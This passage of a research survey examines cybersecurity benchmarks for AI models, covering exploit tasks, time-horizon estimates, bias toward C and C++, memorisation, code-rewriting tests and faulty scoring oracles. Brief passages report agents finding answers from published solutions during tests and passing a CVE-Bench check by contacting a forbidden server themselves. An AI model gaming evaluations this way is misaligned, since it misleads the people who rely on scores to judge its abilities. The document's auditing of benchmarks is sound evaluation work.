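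Experts can also misjudge how hard a task will be for a model. Lee and Brumley mention cases where experienced researchers expected a flaw to give an attacker much less control than Mythos Preview obtained. In one case, Lee and the researcher who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed an approach and rejected it as too complicated. Mythos Preview used that approach successfully, and Cheng and colleagues say its exploit worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones depended on chance. A model may easily handle long, intricate work that puts people off, so a scale based on human judgement can rank tasks in the wrong order for models.

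Andy Zhang and colleagues at Stanford introduced Cybench in 2024, with 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. It grades the difficulty of each task by how long the first successful team took to solve it, rather than by opinion. The times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved no task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic used, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card. Cybench's scale of solving times therefore no longer measures the limits of leading models.

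First-solve times are objective, but they are an imperfect measure of how long one person would need. They come from the fastest of many teams, so a typical professional would probably need longer. Several people may also have shared the work, and the clock kept running while they slept or tried other problems, so a recorded time of 25 hours could represent an afternoon's work by one person or several days' work by a group.

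### Time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks progress across many cyber tasks by how long the tasks take people. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete at a chosen success rate. A horizon of one hour at 50% means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

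The usual method is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

```text
log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)
50% time horizon    = 2^(a / b)
```

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so they are zero at 50%. The value of b measures how quickly the model's success declines with each doubling of task length. If the test includes tasks that are too long for the model, the curve passes through 50% within the range of lengths tested, and the estimate is reasonably reliable.

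Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, researchers have to extend the curve beyond anything they have tested. Small differences then have enormous effects. Suppose that the longest tasks take a person eight hours and that we calculate the horizon from just two success rates:

| Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | About 230 hours |
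| 95% | 90% | About 3,600 hours |

If there were 50 eight-hour tasks, a model with a 90% success rate would solve only two more than a model with 86%. Those two tasks would raise the estimate by a factor of 16, from about six working weeks to nearly two working years. A few broken tasks, or a slightly larger budget for the model, could have the same effect. The estimate also assumes that success keeps declining at the same rate on much longer tasks, which nobody can check without testing models on such tasks.

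Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive to build and to time. Testers would have to pay a skilled person for about five weeks to calibrate a single 200-hour task, and they would have to pay several people to measure how much the time varies from person to person. Until such tasks exist, researchers can say with confidence only that a model like the ones in the table has a horizon longer than eight hours.

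## Testing in C and C++ alone or in several languages

CyberGym and ExploitBench set their tasks in C and C++ programs, as do many tests of whether models can find flaws. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, found that 45 of 93 datasets cover a single language and only seven cover three or more. Twenty-one cover only C or C++. *When Labels Are Scarce* found the same bias in detection research, where Java and Python appear only sporadically and PHP, Ruby and Go hardly at all. Tests of writing secure code cover more languages. A few set the same task in several languages, which is the best way to find out how much the language matters.

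### Why testers choose C and C++

One reason to test in C and C++ is that important software is written in them. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) tests code writing in these languages because critical infrastructure and embedded systems depend on them, and because both are prone to memory errors, such as buffer overflows, that can let an attacker take control of a program. Wei and colleagues chose the same languages because they are used in server, Android and web applications. Web applications are a weak reason for the choice, since developers write most of them in other languages.

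C and C++ also provide far more material for building tests. Wei and colleagues point to the languages' long history and the many CVE records for projects that use them. Juliet has more than twice as many C and C++ programs as Java ones. NIST's whole collection covers more than 150 classes of weakness but, according to Black's list of its languages, includes nothing in Python, JavaScript, Go or Rust.

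The best reason to test in C and C++ alone is that a sanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically. Writing past the end of a buffer is wrong in any program, so the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for. This makes large tests practical. Google's fuzzer had already saved a triggering input for each of CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities. Working from ordinary vulnerability reports is much harder, because 79% of CVEs have no public proof of concept, according to a figure that Nong and colleagues cite. They also describe a benchmark whose makers processed 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 working exploits. This is probably VulnRepairEval, a Python repair test with 23 vulnerabilities.

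### What the restriction leaves out

Suppose a customer of an online shop can read other people's orders by changing the order number in a web address. The code lacks a check on who is asking, but the program doesn't crash or misuse memory. To detect the flaw, a test must include the shop's rules for who may see what, which differ between applications. Such access-control flaws are common in web software, as are SQL injection and other injection flaws. BountyBench includes web systems, but a test that relies on sanitizers can't score these flaws.

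A benchmark limited to C and C++ can still include some of these flaws. VulDetectBench, for example, has many injection flaws. CyberGym has none because its oracle can't detect them, so adding Java to it while keeping the same kind of oracle would help very little.

Other flaws depend on the language. Python and JavaScript have built-in functions that run text as code, which is dangerous if the text comes from a user. C's standard library has no equivalent. MITRE lists 82 types of weakness for C and 86 for C++, and some of them barely apply to other languages. One of Shahid and colleagues' tasks asks for a program that stores a password in a buffer and clears the buffer after use. A C compiler may delete the instruction that clears the buffer because nothing reads the buffer again, which leaves the password in memory.

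Testing only in C and C++ also leaves out memory-safe languages. This omission matters more as developers follow official advice to adopt those languages, because the flaws that remain in their code will mostly be kinds that sanitizers do not detect.

### How language, flaw and oracle become entangled

Testing in several languages doesn't necessarily show what difference the language makes. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 cases based on past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal code. Each case asks a model to write or repair one function in a small project, with or without a hint about security. The languages are Java, C and C++, Python, Go and JavaScript. The model's code must pass functional tests before it is checked for security, and the model gets up to three chances to correct errors. The overall score is a pass rate weighted by the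 severity of the flaw and the kind of task.

More than half of the cases (53) are in Java and only four are in JavaScript. The types of flaw are also very unevenly spread:

| Type of flaw | Cases | Languages | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 15 | C and C++ | Running attack tests |
| SQL injection | 13 | Java, Python, Go | Running attack tests |
| Command injection | 9 | All | Running attack tests |
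| Weak cryptography, hard-coded passwords, leaked information | 5 | Java | Vote by several language models |

A model could score higher in Java than in C for at least three reasons. It might know Java better, it might be better at avoiding injection than memory errors, or the judging models might be more lenient than the attack tests. The total score can't separate these. Command injection is the only common flaw that appears in every language, and one or two cases per language are far too few for a comparison.

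Chen and colleagues had sensible reasons for these choices. They took the cases from real flaws at Alibaba, and an attack test can't easily show whether a cryptographic method is too weak. Internal code is also less likely than public code to be in a model's training data. The benchmark may well suit a company with similar software, but it isn't good for comparing languages.

### Repeating one task instead of pooling different ones

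The mix of flaws in a test can create a large gap in scores between languages even when the language has no effect. Suppose that a model avoids SQL injection 90% of the time and log injection (copying unchecked user input into logs) 40% of the time, whatever language it writes in. It would score 80% on a Python test with 80% SQL injection and 20% log injection, and 50% on a Go test with the proportions reversed. The difference comes entirely from the mix of flaws, but readers could easily mistake it for a weakness in Go.

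If the tester instead sets every task in both languages, the mix is the same and the gap disappears. The tester can also compare results on individual tasks. If a model solves a task in Python and fails it in Go, the cause must be chance or something about Go, its libraries or the translation of the task.

*TOSSS* asks a model to choose between the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function, using 500 pairs in C and C++ and 500 in Java. Without a hint about security, the 14 models averaged 75.6% in C and C++ and 74.0% in Java. The Java pairs come from different projects and contain different flaws, and fixes may be easier to recognize in one language than in the other, so the gap doesn't show that Java is slightly harder. The comparison between models is sounder because they all saw the same pairs.

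### BaxBench: one web service in 14 frameworks

In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and answers requests. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, such as a message board, a calculator and a service that stores credit-card numbers. Models have to build each one in 14 frameworks, which are ready-made toolkits for web applications, so there are 392 tasks in total. Four of the frameworks are for Python, four for JavaScript, three for Go, and one each for PHP, Ruby and Rust, but none are for C or C++.

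The tests communicate with the application only through web requests and, for some checks, inspect its files and database. The same tests therefore work for every framework, and adding a fifteenth would create 28 more tasks without any new tests. Experts wrote the attacks, which cover 13 types of weakness, and refined them on solutions by people and by GPT-4o. A successful attack proves that the application is insecure, but the attacks can miss weaknesses, so the security scores are upper limits.

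In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working applications in about 60% of tasks, the highest rate of the 11 models tested. o3-mini had the highest rate of applications that both worked and resisted every attack, at 35%. Attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working applications. These models are now old, so the results are mainly useful for what they show about languages.

o1 did better in popular languages such as Python and JavaScript than in Rust or PHP. In the less popular frameworks it wrote fewer working applications, and a larger share of the working ones had vulnerabilities. Vero and colleagues connect this with the popularity of the language and the complexity of the framework.

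The test can't fully separate those two causes. It includes only one framework each for PHP and Ruby, and both require the model to spread its code over several files. o1's low score in PHP could come from the language, the framework or the extra files. The samples are also small. o1 made one attempt at each task, so its score for a framework with a given set of instructions is based on 28 programs. The margin of error for a score near 50% is about 18 percentage points either way, and wider for the share of working programs that were insecure.

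The calculator scenario shows that a language can affect security by making an insecure solution much easier to write. The application receives a sum as text and returns the answer. In many languages the shortest solution is to pass the text to a function that runs it as code, which also lets a user run any other code on the server. Secure solutions were 15% longer on average in this scenario, compared with 6% across all scenarios. Go and Rust have no such built-in function, so a model writing in them can't take that shortcut.

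### CWEval: a function and its security test

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller tasks, each requiring a single function, such as one that decides whether a web address is safe to send a user to. The instructions describe the function fully but never mention security, because a developer who isn't thinking about security wouldn't mention it. The 119 tasks are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python and cover 31 types of weakness.

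Every task has two sets of tests that run the code, one to check whether the function works and one to check whether it is secure. A security test might check whether an awkward input makes the function run too long or whether a database still has the right contents afterwards. Peng and colleagues wrote two kinds of reference solution for each task. The secure one passes every test, and the insecure one passes the functional tests but fails a security test. This confirms that the task is solvable and that the security test can catch the flaw it was designed for.

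Testing the same function for both correctness and security prevents misleading results, because a model can avoid vulnerabilities by writing code that does nothing or by refusing to handle anything sensitive. SafeCoder, a method of extra training for security, had looked successful when its developers measured correctness and security on separate benchmarks. On CWEval, the share of CodeLlama 7B's attempts that worked fell from 31% to 15% after SafeCoder training, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 14% to 7%.

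Peng and colleagues had language models translate the tasks into other languages, then checked and corrected each translation by hand. Tasks that make sense in all five languages form a shared core. Another 11 tasks concern memory errors and exist only in C, where an address sanitizer checks whether the code is safe.

### Results by language in 2026

In October 2026, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, published results for 32 models on CWEval. They took three successive generations from each of seven model families, including OpenAI's and Google's, and collected 100 answers to every task from each model, or 380,800 programs in all. (For four of the older models they reused Peng and colleagues' results.)

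Security benchmarks can report two related measures. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 programs work and that 60 of those 80 are also secure. The gap between function and security is 20 percentage points (80% − 60%). The vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security test, which is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure working code more often than the first. But Google's models improved at writing working code almost as quickly as at writing secure code, so their gap on a single attempt hardly changed.

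Excluding the memory tasks, C had the highest vulnerability rate in 27 of the 32 models. Go and C++ came next on average, followed by JavaScript and Python. C still had the highest rate when Santos de Moura and colleagues counted only the 15 types of weakness that the test covers in all five languages. This control, which a pooled comparison lacks, rules out an unusual mix of weaknesses as the reason for C's poor result.

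The 11 memory tasks had the lowest vulnerability rate of any group in every model, so memory errors are not the reason either. C did badly on flaws that people usually associate with web software, such as cross-site scripting, in which a page includes a user's text without making it harmless, so that another visitor's browser may run it as code. Python and Go can make the text safe with a single call, but in C the model has to write its own function, and it often doesn't. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for this weakness was insecure, while its vulnerability rate in Go and Python was close to zero.

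The low rate on memory tasks is not good evidence that models write large C programs safely, because these tasks are short, self-contained functions and many real memory errors depend on code in several places. Even on these tasks, OpenAI's newest models sometimes produced out-of-bounds reads in working programs, which GPT-4o never did.

For individual weaknesses, the differences between languages can be enormous:

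| Weakness | Higher vulnerability rate | Lower vulnerability rate | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of signatures (CWE-347) | Go 73%, C 71% | Python 4% | The code accepts any of a group of signing methods; Python's library makes the programmer name one |
| Unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) | Python 80% | JavaScript 0% | Python code uses an unsafe loader that the task had imported; JavaScript's loader is safe by default |
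| Running input as code (CWE-95) | JavaScript | Python | Python has a standard tool for reading expressions safely; JavaScript doesn't |
| Writing outside a folder (CWE-22) | C, C++, Python | Go | Most Go programs check where the files of an archive will go |

Log injection and HTTP response splitting, by contrast, were both close to the maximum in every language. HTTP response splitting is similar to log injection, but the user's text can add lines to the header of a web reply.

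Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. Their manual inspection of the programs supports this, but the unsafe Python loader is a less clear example because the task itself imported it. The 80% therefore partly reflects how the testers wrote the Python version, although about one program in five used the safe alternative despite the import. Even careful translation can't make a task identical in two languages when their libraries differ. The effect of the libraries is useful to a developer who wants to know what will happen in practice, but it makes it harder for a researcher to measure how well a model understands Python.

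An earlier study of 12 models on CWEval, by Cannavale and colleagues, concluded that language was not a primary factor. The two findings are compatible. Cannavale and colleagues averaged all weaknesses within each language and found that the gap changed between model versions in much the same way in every language. Large differences in opposite directions, like those for signatures and unsafe loading, can cancel out in such an average.

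The small number of tasks limits how far these results generalize. Without the memory tasks, CWEval has 108 tasks for five languages, or about 22 each, and some weaknesses have only one or two. C ranked last for 27 of the 32 models, but this is much weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments would be, because all the models attempted the same tasks and a few unusually hard C tasks would lower every model's score. Santos de Moura and colleagues treat the results for single weaknesses as observations about these tasks, and the 73% and 4% for signatures are best read that way. CWEval is also older than most of the models, so some of their improvement may come from having seen the tasks in training.

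### Many languages in one small test

A long list of languages can make a benchmark look broader than it is. *VADER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 174 vulnerabilities from open-source projects and lists 15 programming languages, but that count includes HTML, CSS and SQL. The model has to name the type of flaw, explain it, repair it and write a plan for testing the repair. At least two security experts score each answer without knowing which model wrote it, giving up to five points for the repair, two for the explanation and three for the classification and test plan.

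In VADER, JavaScript appears in 85 of the 174 cases and Python in 79. C appears in seven, C++ in six, and Java and Ruby in one each. VADER is essentially a test of JavaScript and Python, and it has too few cases in most of its languages to score models on them. The claim that over 75% of the cases involve several languages conflicts with these counts. The counts for all 15 languages add up to 239, only 65 more than the number of cases, so at most 65 cases (37%) can involve more than one language.

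Human scoring has an advantage here because an expert can judge an access-control flaw in PHP as easily as an overflow in C. But it is slow and expensive, which helps explain why the test is small. The six models from early 2025 all scored between 49% and 55%, which is too close for a test this small to rank them reliably.

### A Java-only test has its own blind spots

A benchmark in a different single language has different gaps. For RealSec-bench, the Java test in which fewer than 8% of the models' functions were both correct and secure, Wang and colleagues started from the 4,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub. They ran the static analyser CodeQL on them, picked 532 with many warnings, and obtained over 20,000 possible flaws. After checks by GPT-4.1 and security engineers, they kept 105 tasks from 30 projects.

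Java manages memory itself, so the test has none of the memory flaws that dominate CyberGym. Its coverage of Java's other flaws is also narrow, since 59 of the 105 tasks involve log injection. Command injection, path traversal, unsafe deserialization (the unsafe loading of data described above) and unsafe XML parsing have one task each, so a model could write dangerous code for all four and lose less than four percentage points. The emphasis on log injection also lowers scores, because nearly every model tested on CWEval leaves that weakness in its code.

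Tasks could only be built from flaws that CodeQL has rules for, and a model's answer counts as secure if CodeQL finds nothing wrong with it. When CodeQL does raise a warning, several language models discuss it and another decides whether it is a false alarm. On 89 warnings that people had also checked, this review raised precision from 45% to 82%, but it can't recover flaws that CodeQL missed.

For Java, the breakdown by task type is more useful than a single total score. GPT-4.1 wrote correct and secure code in 80% of the tasks on general code quality. On cryptography and web security, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code 39% of the time, but almost none of it was secure. These models are from 2025 and each group has few tasks, but the difference between the groups is large.

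### Why writing tests cover more languages

The tests in this section show a rough pattern:

| Test | Task | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Write a web backend | Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust | 392 tasks |
| CWEval | Write a function | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 119 tasks |
| SecCodeBench-V2 | Write or repair a function | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python | 98 cases |
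| RealSec-bench | Write a function for a real project | Java | 105 tasks |
| LLM-CSEC | Write a program | C, C++ | 84 prompts |
| *TOSSS* | Choose the repaired version | C, C++, Java | 1,000 pairs |
| VADER | Explain and repair a flaw | 15, mostly JavaScript and Python | 174 cases |

A test of writing code starts from a description of what the program should do, and the same description of a message board can be used for both Ruby and Rust. The model writes the code, so the tester doesn't need to find existing vulnerabilities. If the tests run the program, as in BaxBench and CWEval, much of the checking can also be reused across languages.

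Testing whether a model can find security flaws requires flawed code and a reliable record of what is wrong with it. OSS-Fuzz, Juliet and decades of CVE reports provide many such examples in C and C++, but a tester can't simply translate them into another language. A buffer overflow rewritten in Java usually causes an exception that stops the program but doesn't let an attacker overwrite memory. To build a Java test of similar quality, the tester has to find Java vulnerabilities and write a check for each one.

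The pattern has exceptions. Shahid and colleagues tested code writing only in C and C++ and relied on static analysers, whose rules are specific to each language. *TOSSS* reuses MegaVul, an automated collection of about 17,000 vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Java, so it could add languages with fairly little work if the collection grew. But its label shows only which version of a function came after the fix. A CyberGym-style agent test would also need a working build and an input that triggers the vulnerability for every item.

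### What a C and C++ score implies for other languages

A model that scores much higher than another in C and C++ will probably also score higher in other languages, at least on a similar task. The 14 models in *TOSSS*, ranked by their results without a hint, fall in almost the same order in C and C++ as in Java (a rank correlation of 0.96), and no model moves by more than two places. However, choosing between two versions of a function is a skill that transfers easily between languages, because a repaired function often has an extra check in either one. Small leads are less dependable. GLM-5 came first in C and C++ but GPT-5.4 came first in Java, and no agent in *CWE-bench* was best in every language.

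A model's score in C can't be converted into a score for another language with a single correction, because which language is harder depends on the flaw. Khare and colleagues found that models recognized out-of-bounds errors much better in real Java than in real C and C++. On CWEval, models' Python code had fewer badly checked signatures than their JavaScript code but, with the loader that the task provides, many more cases of unsafe loading.

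A score on memory errors is a poor guide even to the rest of C, since the models did best on CWEval's memory tasks and worst on its other C tasks. An 83% score on CyberGym shows that an agent is very good at triggering known memory errors in C and C++ when it has a description of them. Some of the underlying skill, such as following data through a large codebase, would probably also help in a Java or Python web application. But CyberGym has no items that would help predict how many of that application's access-control flaws the agent would find.

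## Audits of the tests: memorised answers, shortcuts and faulty scoring

A high score can be misleading even for the programming language and types of flaw that a benchmark covers. The model may have seen the answers in training or may rely on cues unrelated to security. The scoring may also be wrong, or the sample too small. Several studies have checked benchmarks for these faults and found some large ones.

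### Memorized answers

The usual check for memorisation compares a model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cutoff. A model that has memorised answers should do better on the older ones. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on CyberGym.

A null result like this is weak evidence unless there are many new items. Suppose memorization raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and a benchmark has 1,400 old items and 100 new ones. The ten-point gap has a standard error of about five points, so a significance test at the usual 5% level would miss it about half the time. Many tests have far fewer new items. *VULPO* (2025), which presents a method for training vulnerability detectors, had 31 new pairs left after filtering. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), 16 combinations of agent, model and task postdated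 the model's cutoff, but they involved only three vulnerabilities. The paper warns that a pooled comparison would count the same three repeatedly, and that any difference might come from the platform or task difficulty.

The dates can be wrong. *Harness or Model?* (2026), which uses a private set of programming tasks, fixed a list of training cutoffs before testing and accepted only problems dated more than 30 days after the latest cutoff. The researchers also asked the models for their cutoffs, but DeepSeek's model gave three different answers. A vulnerability's official publication date can also be later than its fix, so a model may have seen the fix for an apparently new flaw. *PentestEval* (2025) reduces this problem by including undisclosed flaws in its "new" group. *JavaVulBench* (2026) asks users to report two scores, one for all items and one for those published after the model's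 cutoff.

A second approach is to keep items private. *CWE-bench* withholds 150 of its 250 items, so an agent can't have read their answers online. But anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the items, and the developer could in principle keep them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set addresses only one. Another kind arises during the test, when agents sometimes look for answers outside the intended task. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its answers came from published solutions.

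Newly written items avoid both problems for a while. *CTFusion* (2026) enters agents in live hacking competitions, where no solutions exist yet, and compares the results with those on NYU CTF Bench, an older public set. GPT-4.1 solved 7.1% of the live problems and 16.9% of the old ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 6.2% and 15.0%. However, the old problems may simply have been easier, and the researchers had no good way to separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

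A more direct test is to withhold the evidence and see whether the model can still answer. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with BOTS v1, an old public test in which security analysts answer questions by searching computer logs. Without seeing any logs, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 50% and 55%, while GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 scored between 13% and 18%. If the answers could be guessed from the questions, all six models should have done well, so memorisation is a likely explanation for the higher scores. BOTS v1 tests log analysis, not code security, but the result shows how much an old public benchmark can overstate a model's skill.

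Some statistical methods are meant to detect from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given benchmark. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three under realistic conditions and found none reliable enough. One flagged ordinary differences between two sets of items as signs of training, and another couldn't clearly separate the parts of a benchmark that a model had trained on from those it hadn't.

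### Rewriting code without changing its meaning

A model can score well on code it has never seen if flawed functions share an irrelevant feature, such as a style of comment. Researchers test for such shortcuts by rewriting programs without changing what they do, as in SecLLMHolmes.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six models trained to classify functions. They used Devign and VulDeePecker, another set of C and C++ code, and rewrote the code in 11 ways, including renaming the function, reordering its parameters and adding comments or code that never runs.

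The rewrites lowered accuracy on Devign by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and F1 on VulDeePecker by 0.043. The models originally averaged 65.7% on Devign, and calling every function safe would have scored about 54%, so the rewrites removed about a fifth of the models' lead over that baseline.

Training on rewritten code helped the models cope only with the particular rewrite they had trained on. When Risse and Böhme applied the same rewrite to the training and test data, the models recovered about two-thirds of the loss. When the two rewrites differed, the models did worse than if they had trained on the original code, and the losses grew to 3.2 points on Devign and 0.059 on VulDeePecker.

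In a second experiment, the researchers paired about 13,100 flawed functions from Devign with their repaired versions. The models' average accuracy fell from 65.7% on the ordinary test to 43.4% on the pairs. Risse and Böhme concluded that the models couldn't distinguish a flawed function from its fix. But a model that couldn't tell them apart would score about 50%, and CodeBERT scored only 29.4%, so it must often have labelled the flawed version safe and the repaired version flawed. The models were not responding to the flaw, but the repaired functions may have contained some other cue, perhaps because a different team had extracted them.

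### The same test on current agents

These were small models by today's standards, but much stronger ones are also sensitive to rewritten code. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested six agents on items from CyberGym without giving them a description of the flaw. They used 2,047 real commits to compile a list of changes that developers routinely make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. A language model then applied 21 of these changes to the test projects. The researchers rebuilt each project, ran its own tests and confirmed that the original proof of concept still worked.

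They also tried several artificial rewrites on the strongest agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Layout changed | 66.7% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Unused code added | 53.3% |
| Names replaced | 23.3% |
| Developers' changes, average of 21 kinds | 36.8% |

Across all six agents, the average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% after the developers' changes. A few changes helped some agents, and one raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol four times the budget closed only part of the gap. In most of the failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent stopped before using up its budget and submitted an input that didn't work.

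The researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve with enough effort, so its 63.3% is not a score for CyberGym as a whole. The sample is also small, with 17 or 18 rewritten programs for each kind of change. All six agents' original scores are multiples of 1/30, which is consistent with as few as ten tasks run three times each. The averages are therefore much more reliable than the result for any one kind of change.

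The researchers also tested the agent on versions of each project from shortly before and after the one in CyberGym, and it often failed. This is weaker evidence, because they included only projects where the agent had already succeeded, and an agent that succeeds 63% of the time would fail on some repeats even with unchanged code.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, found that renaming made almost no difference. They made 23 altered versions of each of 16 Python hacking challenges and ran 13 model configurations five times on every version. The models solved 98.0% of the originals, 97.3% after renaming, and 64.0% after redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments were inserted together. Nearly all the failures happened because the models ran out of budget, so the insertions seem to have slowed them down rather than misled them.

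Program size probably explains much of the disagreement. A model can read a short Python script in full and work out what each variable does, but in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines it has to use names to decide where to look. Some of the Python challenges were also too easy to reveal much. In three of them, the agent only had to run a script provided with the challenge.

Research on general programming tasks suggests that stronger reasoning makes models less sensitive to rewriting. In *TREAT* (2025), GPT-5's score of 99.5% barely moved under any rewrite, while GPT-4o's fell by between 12.5% and 28.3%. The scaffold also matters. In *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), which tested agents on repairing ordinary bugs, Qwen 3.6 27B was among the models least affected by rewriting when it used one scaffold, but the most affected when it used another.

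A lower score on rewritten code doesn't prove that a model had memorized the original, because the new version may be harder to follow, as it might be for a person. Repeating the experiment on flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff would help separate the two explanations.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Scoring faults can have a larger effect than any of these. In July 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of problems that can arise in tests of agents. Its three parts cover the tasks, the scoring, and how openly the makers report a benchmark's weaknesses. The scoring checks depend on the scoring method. For example, if a benchmark runs tests on the agent's code, its makers should measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If it uses a model as a judge, they should show that the model's judgments agree with people's.

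The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

They then used it to revise *CVE-Bench* (2025), whose 40 web vulnerabilities are all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Two of its checks were faulty. One was meant to detect an attack that makes a database pause, but it only looked for the pause command in the database's log and didn't confirm that the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 40 tasks. The other was meant to detect when an agent made the application contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. This inflated scores by another 10 points.

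According to the paper's abstract, the checklist reduced overestimation "by 33%". The introduction gives this figure "in absolute terms", meaning 33 percentage points rather than a third of the original overestimation. A fall from 50% to 17%, for example, would be a cut of 33 points, or about two-thirds of the starting figure.

Later versions of CVE-Bench include the corrections, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), but the old version remained in use. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. Some of that score may come from the faulty checks, so it may not be comparable with results on the corrected versions.

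### Errors made by different oracles

The three main kinds of oracle tend to fail in different ways.

| Oracle | Accepts a wrong answer when | Rejects a right answer when |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | No rule covers the flaw | A rule flags code that is safe in context |
| Running the program | The tests don't reach the fault | The test set-up is broken or expects one particular result |
| Judging model | A false explanation sounds plausible | A correct explanation differs from the expected one |

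Static rules take few resources to run and give the same answer every time, but they miss many flaws. CodeQL, which the Java benchmark RealSec-bench uses to judge whether code is secure, found only 45 of the 150 flaws in CASTLE's small C programs. Its rules for Java may be better, but a clean result from one analyser is weak evidence that code is secure.

Running the program gives much stronger evidence that a particular attack works, but it is less good at showing that a patch is right, because no set of tests covers everything. Lbath and colleagues therefore say that a correct patch must pass the tests and stop the proof-of-concept attack, but that doing both doesn't prove it correct. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that this overstated the share of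 correct programs by about 31 points. Faulty tests can also make scores too low. In OSWorld, a test of using a computer, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

Results also depend on how strict the check is. In *POMA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models ten tasks on reproducing vulnerabilities in real software. To pass, an input had to have a valid format, satisfy the conditions of the flaw, affect only the vulnerable version and cause the expected crash. No model met all four requirements on any task. A looser check would probably have passed some of these attempts, but ten tasks are too few to show how much difference it would make.

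Models used as judges can assess explanations, which the other two methods cannot. In *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 compared models' explanations of a flaw with reference explanations that experts had verified. The researchers reviewed 400 of its decisions and disagreed with 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances, so the judge was slightly too strict. They report that 30.3% of the models' correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. If the judge's error rates were the same for those verdicts, the true share would be about 29%.

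Judging an explanation is much harder without a reference explanation. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example in which an out-of-date comment wrongly says that a function frees some memory. Both the model and the judge accepted the comment as correct. The researchers instead make the model record each memory operation in a fixed format, and ordinary software can check most of this record against the code. They say this exposes 87% of the errors that judges of free-form explanations miss.

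Hu and colleagues also say that about 60% of correct verdicts came with invented or uncheckable claims, but their detailed results suggest a lower figure for most models. Between 19% and 34% of answers contained uncheckable claims. Only Claude Sonnet 5 often cited outside knowledge, such as a CVE record, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

### Sampling error

A benchmark with perfect answers and scoring would still contain only a sample of possible flaws. For a score p on n items, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

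```text
margin = 1.96 × square root of [ p × (1 − p) / n ]
```

Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, or 44%. The formula gives a margin of 15 points either way, while Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a range of 30% to 59%. Halving a margin takes four times as many items. The same model's 83.1% on CyberGym's 1,507 items has a margin of only about two points.

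These calculations assume that the items are independent, which they often aren't. All 41 ExploitBench flaws are in V8, so a model that is strong on V8 will do better on many of them at once. The uncertainty about its skill on other software is therefore larger than the formula gives. The margin also leaves out the effect of the set-up. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for GLM-5.1 of 84.0% with one scaffold and 68.7% with another, a far larger gap than sampling error would produce on a benchmark of CyberGym's size.

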